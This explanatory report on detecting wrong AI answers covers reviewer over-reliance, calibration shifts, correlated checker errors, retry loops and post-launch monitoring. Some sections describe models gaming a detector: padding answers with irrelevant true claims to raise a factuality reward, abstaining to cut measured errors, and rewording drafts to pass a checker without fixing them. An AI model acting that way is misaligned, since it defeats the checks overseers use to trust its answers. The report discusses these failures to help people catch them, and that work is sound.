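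Participants accepted 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Their alternative was to do more research, so rejecting a right verdict would have taken more time but not necessarily caused an error. They were almost as confident in their own decisions when the AI was wrong as when it was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to report the same experiment, gives average confidence of about 5.7 out of 7 when the AI was wrong and 5.8 when it was right.

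People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, which researchers call disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it. Scores that are too low can also cause it. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people ignored more of an AI's good advice when it understated its confidence, so the advice improved their accuracy less. Recalibration changes the scores that reviewers see, so it could also change their decisions.

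### A reviewer who usually agrees

Automation bias can make a reviewer a much weaker safeguard than their unaided accuracy suggests. Suppose software refers 1,000 claims to a reviewer, and its true-or-false verdicts are right on 60% of them. The reviewer is right 80% of the time when working alone, but when shown the software's verdicts, they accept them for 70% of the claims and judge only the other 30% independently.

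| | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's 400 errors that the reviewer corrects | 320 | 96 |
| AI's 600 right verdicts that the reviewer spoils | 120 | 36 |
| Errors that remain | 200 | 340 |

The reviewer now corrects 24% of the AI's errors instead of 80%, and the reviewer's error rate in the formula for the referral threshold is 34% instead of 20%.

The example assumes that the reviewer accepts right and wrong verdicts equally often. Real people are more selective. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, the group without scores corrected about 48% of the AI's wrong answers and spoiled about 17% of its right ones. If a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, this kind of review improves accuracy only when

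$$(1-a) \times 0.48 > a \times 0.17$$

which means that a must be below about 0.74. The review helped in the experiment because only half of the AI's answers were right. If 90% had been right and people had behaved in the same way, their decisions would have been only about 79% accurate. People would probably change their behaviour with a better AI, so a platform should measure it by mixing cases with known answers into the queue and counting the errors that reviewers correct and the right verdicts they spoil.

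### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested what a review screen should show. Their AI fact-checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses by searching the web, 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and majority votes among people recruited online were right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority votes were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the majority votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

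The researchers then gave the low-confidence sentences to ten separate groups, nine of which had some form of help from the AI. Only one form of help significantly improved accuracy, which was showing search results and quoted evidence without a verdict. Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences was 73.3% with this help, compared with 69.3% for unaided reviewers. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with the evidence were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% without it. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided reviewers.

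Adding the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence raised accuracy to 84% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided reviewers where it was wrong. Showing only the overall verdict and the confidence score also significantly reduced accuracy where the AI was wrong. The reduction from showing the verdict alone fell just short of significance, so the experiment doesn't show that adding the score made people less accurate. But the score didn't prevent over-reliance, even though it was fairly well calibrated, the screen explained what it meant, and it was low for every sentence the AI got wrong.

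Combining the AI's confident verdicts with votes by people who saw the evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. Some of the gain over 89.3% may come from practice, because these people took part later and some had already done the task. In a further round, the combination reached 90.3% with more practised, unassisted reviewers. Evidence no longer gave a significant benefit by then, so it may help mainly beginners. Showing people the AI's verdicts and confidence in that round made them less accurate than working alone.

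The layout also affects whether people read the evidence. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the documents opened on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The share was 83% among people who saw no written explanation and 55% to 57% in the groups that saw one. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the evidence improved decisions.

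### Deciding first and hiding the score

Another approach is to hide the verdict until the reviewer has made a decision. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved puzzles before they saw the AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it 82% of the time if they had rated their confidence in their own answer the lowest, and 36% of the time if they had rated it the highest. This suggests that deciding first gives people something to weigh the advice against. However, the analysis covered only 27 people, and someone who is confidently wrong may reject good advice. Deciding first also takes time on every case, including those where the AI is right.

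A platform could also show the score only for types of content where tests have found it reliable, but none of these experiments tested that design. Jain and colleagues provide the best evidence for a simpler design, in which software uses the score to choose cases for review but shows reviewers neither the score nor the verdict.

### Moderators and professional fact-checkers

Most of these results come from people recruited online, and few studies test professionals. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 experienced Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. Moderators were 1.34 seconds (7.4%) faster per post when the screen marked and labelled the harmful parts. Telling them which rule a post broke didn't make them faster, and most looked at the rule only when in doubt.

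Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on hateful posts with a wrong explanation or on posts that broke no rule. This is an encouraging sign that experienced moderators can resist bad advice. But the screen showed no confidence scores, and 80% of the posts were hateful and had correct explanations, which were based on human annotations instead of a model's output. The researchers also measured accuracy against labels from online workers, which may be less reliable than the moderators' own judgements. *Power Echoes* (2026), by contrast, cites earlier research in which moderators tended to rely too much on algorithmic suggestions.

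Software can also predict when reviewers are likely to disagree with each other. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, trained a model to do this for moderators and sent the cases it flagged to a panel. Moderators who tried it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently, but this doesn't show that they resolved them more accurately.

The professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) said they base their verdicts on evidence, and at least one doubted that AI deals with truth at all. Their preference for evidence fits the results from online reviewers, but interviews can't show whether a confidence score would change fact-checkers' decisions.

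## What goes wrong when a score is used beyond the conditions it was tested in?

A team that tests a detector before launch learns its error rates for one set of questions, one version of the language model and one way of using the scores. These conditions tend to change later, as users bring new topics, the developer upgrades the model, or someone adds a loop that retries rejected drafts. The detector still produces scores between 0 and 1, so the team can easily miss that what the scores mean has changed.

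### New topics and new models

The share of wrong answers can vary widely between topics. *HalluScan* tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The models hallucinated in 2.5% of answers to multiple-choice commonsense questions, 74% of answers to open questions and 93% of answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

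The study then chose thresholds on one set of questions and applied them to the others. Thresholds from the open questions or TruthfulQA had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.82 to 0.85 on those two sets but 0.06 on the commonsense questions, where almost every flag was a false alarm. Even the higher figures are poor, because flagging every answer would give 0.85 on the open questions and 0.96 on TruthfulQA. The thresholds mostly reflected the error rate in the data used to set them.

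Changing the model can also reverse how a detector ranks answers. On these small models, three of the six methods gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Semantic entropy probably did this because the models' correct answers varied more in meaning than their hallucinations did. The study reversed these scores, which requires labelled answers. The three methods then had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53, so they were nearly useless with or without the reversal.

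A detector can still rank outputs well in new conditions while its probabilities are badly wrong. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) describes a detector that turns an answer into a network of concepts and scores each link, such as the one between "fire" and "extinguish". It combines the model's token probabilities, entailment by the source and agreement with ten further samples. Without any training, it separated hallucinated links from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.793 on 1,350 answers from three open models. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between its scores and the observed frequencies, was 0.349.

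The poor calibration comes from the starting assumption. The detector computes the probability that a link is sound as

$$P = b + a\,u$$

where b is the weight of the supporting evidence, u is the remaining uncertainty and a is the base rate of sound links, which Kaman sets to 0.5. In the test data about 93% of links were sound. A link with b = 0.5 and u = 0.4 gets a score of 0.70, but would get 0.87 if a were 0.93.

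Kaman advises against carrying a fixed threshold from one system to another. A team can instead recalibrate on a small labelled sample from the new system, or have reviewers check a fixed share of links, starting with the riskiest. Checking the riskiest 20% found 60% of the hallucinated links. But if 30% of links became wrong, reviewers who checked only 20% of all links could find at most two thirds of the errors.

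A score's performance can also vary with the kind of content. The part of Kaman's score that comes from the model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.623 on concepts with emotional associations and 0.654 on neutral ones. The gap is small, but an overall figure would not show it. All the answers were in English, so a team that works in another language would need to repeat the test.

### Calibrating within groups

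A score can be calibrated on average but too high or too low for every identifiable kind of answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) gives an example from computer security questions. Among answers with a confidence of 70% to 80%, 74.7% were right, so the scores looked calibrated. But when the model's written reasoning covered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

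Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires scores to match outcomes within each group on a list. The groups can overlap. The method works as follows:

1. A team collects answers with known outcomes, gives each a confidence score and notes which groups it belongs to.
2. Software finds the combination of group and score where confidence and accuracy differ most, giving more weight to combinations with many answers.
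3. It replaces the score of those answers with their actual accuracy.
4. It repeats the search until the remaining gaps are small.

Fedorova and colleagues used groups based on topic and on ten yes-or-no questions about the model's reasoning, such as whether it corrected itself. They measured the result with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% for Qwen3-8B's answers on four benchmarks.

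Calibrating by topic made the most difference in the worst cases. After ordinary recalibration on all PopQA questions together, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in the worst topic was 0.436, equivalent to a gap of about 66 percentage points. Calibrating by topic reduced the squared gap to 0.090, equivalent to about 30 points.

The corrections transferred less well to other benchmarks. The table shows Brier scores for some of the combinations.

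| Fitted on | Used on | No recalibration | All questions together | By topic and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.112 |
| PopQA | MMLU | 0.233 | 0.439 | 0.269 |
| PopQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.109 |
| TriviaQA | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.242 | 0.169 |
| MMLU | PopQA | 0.382 | 0.464 | 0.259 |

Ordinary recalibration made the scores worse in five of the twelve possible transfers. Recalibration with both topic and reasoning groups made them worse in only one, from PopQA to MMLU. Fedorova and colleagues also found that using reasoning groups alone usually transferred better than using both, perhaps because signs of doubt mean much the same on any subject.

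Beating no recalibration is a low bar, because every transferred calibrator in the table does worse than a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy on that dataset. Qwen3-8B got 83% of the MMLU questions and 21% of the PopQA questions right. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.83 on MMLU would have a Brier score of 0.139, and using 0.21 on PopQA would have a score of 0.166. A small labelled sample of the new questions would therefore have been more useful than an elaborate calibrator fitted on other data.

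### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. If the second checker misses 90% of the errors that the first one misses, 18% get past both, so adding the second checker lowers the share of missed errors by only two percentage points.

Real checkers seem to share many of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast language models on 5,003 judgements that people had also made. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time on Jev's most confident errors and 86.5% of the time on the Decider's. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been about half. Sending doubtful cases from a decision model to a fast language model improved accuracy by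 at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen on the test items.

These figures probably exaggerate the overlap. When every model disagrees with a human label, the label may be wrong, as most of the re-examined labels were in the comparison of JEV with GPT-6 Astra. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested models on opinions about quality, such as essay ratings, where models may share a stricter standard than the human raters. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found overlap. Errors were more alike among models with the same developer or base architecture, and among accurate models, so a more accurate checker could be less independent.

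The problem is worst when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six open models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Every model was also more likely to accept its own errors than errors by the others, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5 after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a model that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own.

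Hiding the proposed answer doesn't solve this. When the models answered the same question afresh, they repeated the original error, or gave a compatible one, in 79.0% of cases. Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower check, in which the model produces a rival answer and names a visible detail that would distinguish the two. A fresh copy of the model then records that detail without seeing either answer, and the original answer stands only if the observation supports it. This check accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best alternative that judged independently of the proposed answer. An earlier version withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances, but also 12.1% of the right ones.

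A model that agrees with itself more often is not necessarily more accurate. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured how often each of ten models confirmed that its own output met the criterion it was written to meet. The more consistent models reproduced more of the clinical mistakes in a physician-validated set. This is only an association across ten models, but it is a reason not to treat self-agreement as evidence of accuracy.

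People can also miss the same errors as an automated checker. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model checking flawed chains of reasoning caught all the contradictions and 95.6% of the hallucinations, but only 28.4% of the omissions. Omissions were also the hardest errors for human readers, since nothing on the page is visibly wrong. A reviewer who reads only the text is therefore unreliable for catching omissions. A checklist of what the answer must contain would give both the reviewer and the model specific items to look for.

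### Retrying until a draft passes

When a detector rejects a draft, an obvious response is to have the model write another. Suppose that on a hard question 95% of drafts are wrong, and that the detector passes 10% of wrong drafts and 90% of right ones. A single attempt shows the user a wrong answer with probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% and a right one with probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The other 86% of the time it shows nothing. If each new draft is independent, the chance of showing a wrong answer within n attempts is

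$$\frac{0.095}{0.095 + 0.045}\,(1 - 0.86^n)$$

which is 36% for five attempts, 53% for ten and 68% with no limit. The detector is exactly as accurate as before, but the retries have replaced nearly all the refusals with answers that are usually wrong.

Retries also raise the overall error rate. Suppose that 10% of questions are as hard as this one, and that the model is right 95% of the time on the other 90%. With one attempt per question, 1.8% of the answers shown are wrong. With unlimited retries, 7.3% are wrong, because hard questions that would have ended in a refusal now get an answer.

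Each rejection is evidence that the question is hard, so a pass on a later attempt deserves less confidence. In this example, the detector's pass means the following:

| The draft passes on | Chance that it is right |
| --- | --- |
| First attempt | 98% |
| Second attempt | 93% |
| Third attempt | 72% |
| Fourth attempt | 45% |

A team that calibrated the detector on first drafts would assign 98% to all four. The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts and withhold the answer after that. A team that wants more attempts should calibrate each one separately, or test the complete loop and count errors in the final answers users see.

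Real drafts are not independent, which can make an error more or less likely to get through. A detector that reliably recognises a particular falsehood will keep rejecting it. But if the model sees the detector's comments, it may change its answer enough to pass without correcting the error. A detector that approves a mistake can also cause the model to keep it in later drafts. Jin and colleagues fed each verdict and its explanation back to the model for five rounds. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong ended up both wrong and accepted, and the loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

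### Training a model against a detector

A detector's catch rate can fall when developers use the detector to train a model. If they reward the model whenever the detector approves its answer, the model learns to write answers that get approved. Suppose that 15 of 100 answers contain errors and the detector catches ten of them. Training could remove those ten and leave the other five. The detector would then report no errors, and its catch rate would have dropped from 67% to zero.

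A model trained on a factuality score can also raise it without correcting any errors. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes training Llama-3.1-8B with rewards based on VeriScore, which extracts claims from an answer and checks them with web searches. The basic reward was F/(T + 1), where T is the number of claims and F is the number that the searches support. An answer with ten claims, six of them supported, earns 6/11, or 0.55. Adding 20 supported but irrelevant claims raises the reward to 26/31, or 0.84, although the four unsupported claims remain.

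In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The table shows the results with different rewards. The last column shows how GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the untrained model.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model |
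| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the best factuality scores but the least useful answers. Adding a language model's judgement of relevance, based on comparing the answer with one from the untrained model, lowered precision by a few points but made the answers slightly better than the untrained model's.

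Researchers disagree about whether such training improves factuality. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained Llama-3.1-8B with this method and four others and compared them on the same tests. The only significant improvements over the untrained model were one small gain and one artefact. The artefact came from FAITH, a method whose rewards favour short answers. Its biographies had the highest precision of any method, but they contained only 0.6 claims on average, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model. After FAITH training, the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 17.0%.

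The retraining was shorter than in the original papers and changed only a small set of added weights, so longer training could still produce real gains. The rewards also did not create all the padding. About two fifths of the long answers from every method contained true but irrelevant claims, and removing those claims lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies by 7 points.

Using a score as a training reward can also penalize true statements. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims, and among those they agreed on, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on these verdicts could learn to leave out true facts that are hard to find online.

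A model can also easily improve its score by refusing to answer. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) found that one comparison method, knowledge probing, reduced hallucinations mainly by abstaining much more often. A test of a trained model should therefore report the number of relevant claims and the abstention rate alongside the share of claims that are correct. The test should also use a detector that wasn't used in training, and people should check some of the answers, because another detector of the same type may miss the same errors.

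### Learning only from flagged items

A detector can also distort its own training data. If people review only the answers it flags, their corrections contain few examples of the errors it misses. Suppose 300 of an assistant's answers contain a wrong date and 200 contain a misattributed quotation. If the detector catches 90% of the wrong dates but only 10% of the misattributed quotations, reviewers will see 270 of the date errors and only 20 of the quotation errors.

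| Error | Answers with the error | Flagged and corrected | Not reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong date | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Misattributed quotation | 200 | 20 | 180 |

The review records contain 290 errors, which gives an error rate of 2.9% when the true rate is 5%. Misattributed quotations also seem rare in the records, at 7% of errors when the actual share is 40%. The detector appears to catch 100% of errors, when it really catches 58%, because every known error is one that it flagged.

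Retraining can make this worse if the software stores unreviewed answers as correct. The new training data will then contain 180 misattributed quotations labelled "correct" and 20 labelled "wrong". The next version of the detector will probably catch even fewer of them, so fewer will appear in the review records and the problem will seem to have gone away. Training only on reviewed answers avoids the false labels but leaves just 20 misattributed quotations to learn from.

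People can break the loop by also reviewing a random sample of unflagged answers. Suppose the detector flags 500 answers, including 210 false alarms, and passes 9,500, including 210 with errors. A 5% sample of the passed answers is 475, which would contain about 10 of the missed errors. The team can multiply the number of errors found by 20 to estimate the total missed, and give these examples 20 times the weight in training. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 65, but reviewing only the flagged answers would have given an estimate of zero missed errors.

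Early deletion of AI-written notes on X creates a version of this problem, because later models can't learn which deleted notes would have succeeded.

### Scores passed from one agent to another

A score often loses its context when an AI agent moves from one step to the next or passes results to another agent. Suppose one agent finds a 2005 web page that names *Titanic* as the highest-earning film, and a checker gives the claim 0.95 for faithfulness to the page. If the next agent receives only the claim and the number, it may treat 0.95 as the probability that the claim is true.

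Agents can also count the same evidence several times. Suppose three agents read the same page and each reports a claim with 80% confidence. A fourth agent that starts from even odds and treats the reports as independent will multiply the odds by 4 for each report, reaching 64 to 1, or a 98.5% chance that the claim is true. Because all three reports rely on the same page, the right figure is still 80%. The same error can occur within a single detector. Kaman notes that two of the three evidence sources in the concept network share the same ten samples, so the combined uncertainty is probably too low.

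As with the claims in a long text, multiplying calibrated scores for single steps can give the wrong score for the whole task when the steps' outcomes are related. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how related these outcomes are in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*.

In tests on ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores through text commands, successful steps tended to occur together, so multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the agents' reliability. When an agent's combined score is far too high, overconfidence at individual steps is the more likely cause. Lin and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

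Averaging over a whole run can hide when the overconfidence starts. Suppose 1,000 runs reach step 5, where the agent's confidence of success is 0.80 and 85% of the runs eventually succeed. By step 40, 100 runs are still going, and the agent's confidence is again 0.80, but only 30% succeed. Over all 1,100 scores, the success rate is 80%, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues therefore measure calibration separately at fixed points in the run. In real runs of up to 50 steps, they also found that pooling the figures hid overconfidence at late stages.

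When one agent passes a score to another, it should include a short record of what the score measures, which evidence and model version it came from, and how many searches and attempts came before it. The number of searches matters because a calibrator fitted before a search can be wrong afterwards, as Chhikara's experiments showed. The receiving agent also needs to know whether it can undo its next action. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. Both could have the same probability of error, but only the email needs a check beforehand.

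### Unequal errors between groups

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. Suppose a moderation model wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts in a platform's most common dialect and 10% in a less common one, perhaps because it misclassifies friendly slang as insults. If 9,000 harmless posts are in the common dialect and 1,000 are in the other, the model wrongly flags 2.8% overall. The platform might find that rate acceptable, even though harmless posts in the less common dialect are five times as likely to be flagged.

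Calibrating within each group helps if the same score means different things for different groups, but it doesn't equalise their error rates. In the next example, the score is the probability that a post breaks the rules, and it is perfectly calibrated in both groups. The platform flags posts that score 0.8 and leaves up those that score 0.05.

| Per 1,000 posts | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
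| Posts that score 0.8 | 100 | 300 |
| Posts that score 0.05 | 900 | 700 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 20 of 875 (2.3%) | 60 of 725 (8.3%) |
| Harmful posts missed | 45 of 125 (36%) | 35 of 275 (13%) |

Harmless posts in group B are more than three times as likely to be flagged as those in group A, because more of group B's posts score 0.8. Harmful posts in group A are more likely to stay up. A platform could use different thresholds to bring the false alarm rates closer together, but it would then treat posts with the same score differently depending on the group. Recalibrating the scores does not remove that choice. Biased labels are another problem. If the people who labelled the posts misread the same slang, a calibrated score will reproduce their mistake.

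Improving average performance can even harm the worst-off group. Fedorova and colleagues also applied their method to detecting unsafe responses, grouped by the topic of the request. Adding groups based on 15 questions about the model's reasoning improved the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.102, but the calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106. That increase is not much larger than its statistical uncertainty, and this test compared topics rather than dialects, but the same thing could happen to any group whose results a platform doesn't report separately.

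To measure false alarm rates for small groups, a platform needs to sample their posts deliberately. Estimating a rate of 10% to within about 3 percentage points takes roughly 400 harmless posts from the group. If the group writes a tenth of all posts, a simple random sample would need about 4,000 harmless posts to include that many.

### Monitoring after launch

Each of these failures leaves some evidence, but often not in the detector's own figures. The table lists a check for each.

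| Failure | What to check | Warning sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New topic, language or model | A fresh random sample with labels after every change | Ranking or calibration differs from the original test |
| Shared errors | Cases where the writer and the checker agree with high confidence | People find errors that both models missed |
| Retries | Accuracy by attempt number | Later passes are wrong more often |
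| Training against a detector | Human review, a separate detector, claim counts and abstentions | Only the detector used in training reports an improvement |
| Learning from flagged items | Random unflagged items | Errors of a kind that rarely gets a flag |
| Scores passed between agents | Success rates at fixed steps | Confidence stays level while success falls |
| Unequal errors | False alarms and misses by group, with extra samples from small groups | A gap that the overall rate hides |

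Random audits of unflagged items are the most useful of these checks because they don't depend on the detector's scores. They can be small, but finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that errors are rare. If a reviewer reads n random items and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Reading 300 items without finding an error therefore only rules out rates above about 1%. The auditors should not see the scores, since people tend to accept a software verdict they have already seen.

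When errors are rare, a team can audit more of the items that scored near the threshold and fewer of the rest. It must then weight each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, or the estimated error rate will be too high. Some of the sample should still come from the items with the highest confidence, where shared and systematic errors collect.

Planting known errors in the stream takes less work, because nobody has to search for them. But Liu and colleagues' comparison of decision models showed that artificial errors can be much easier to catch than natural ones. Planted errors are a good way to check that the detector is still running and reviewers are paying attention, but they lead to underestimates of how many real errors get through.

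The share of items that the detector flags is the easiest signal to monitor because it needs no labels. A sudden change usually means that the questions, the model or the detector has changed, and a team can label a new sample before relying on the old threshold again. However, the number of errors can grow while the number of flags stays level or falls if a model has been trained against the detector, or if the detector has been trained on its own flags.
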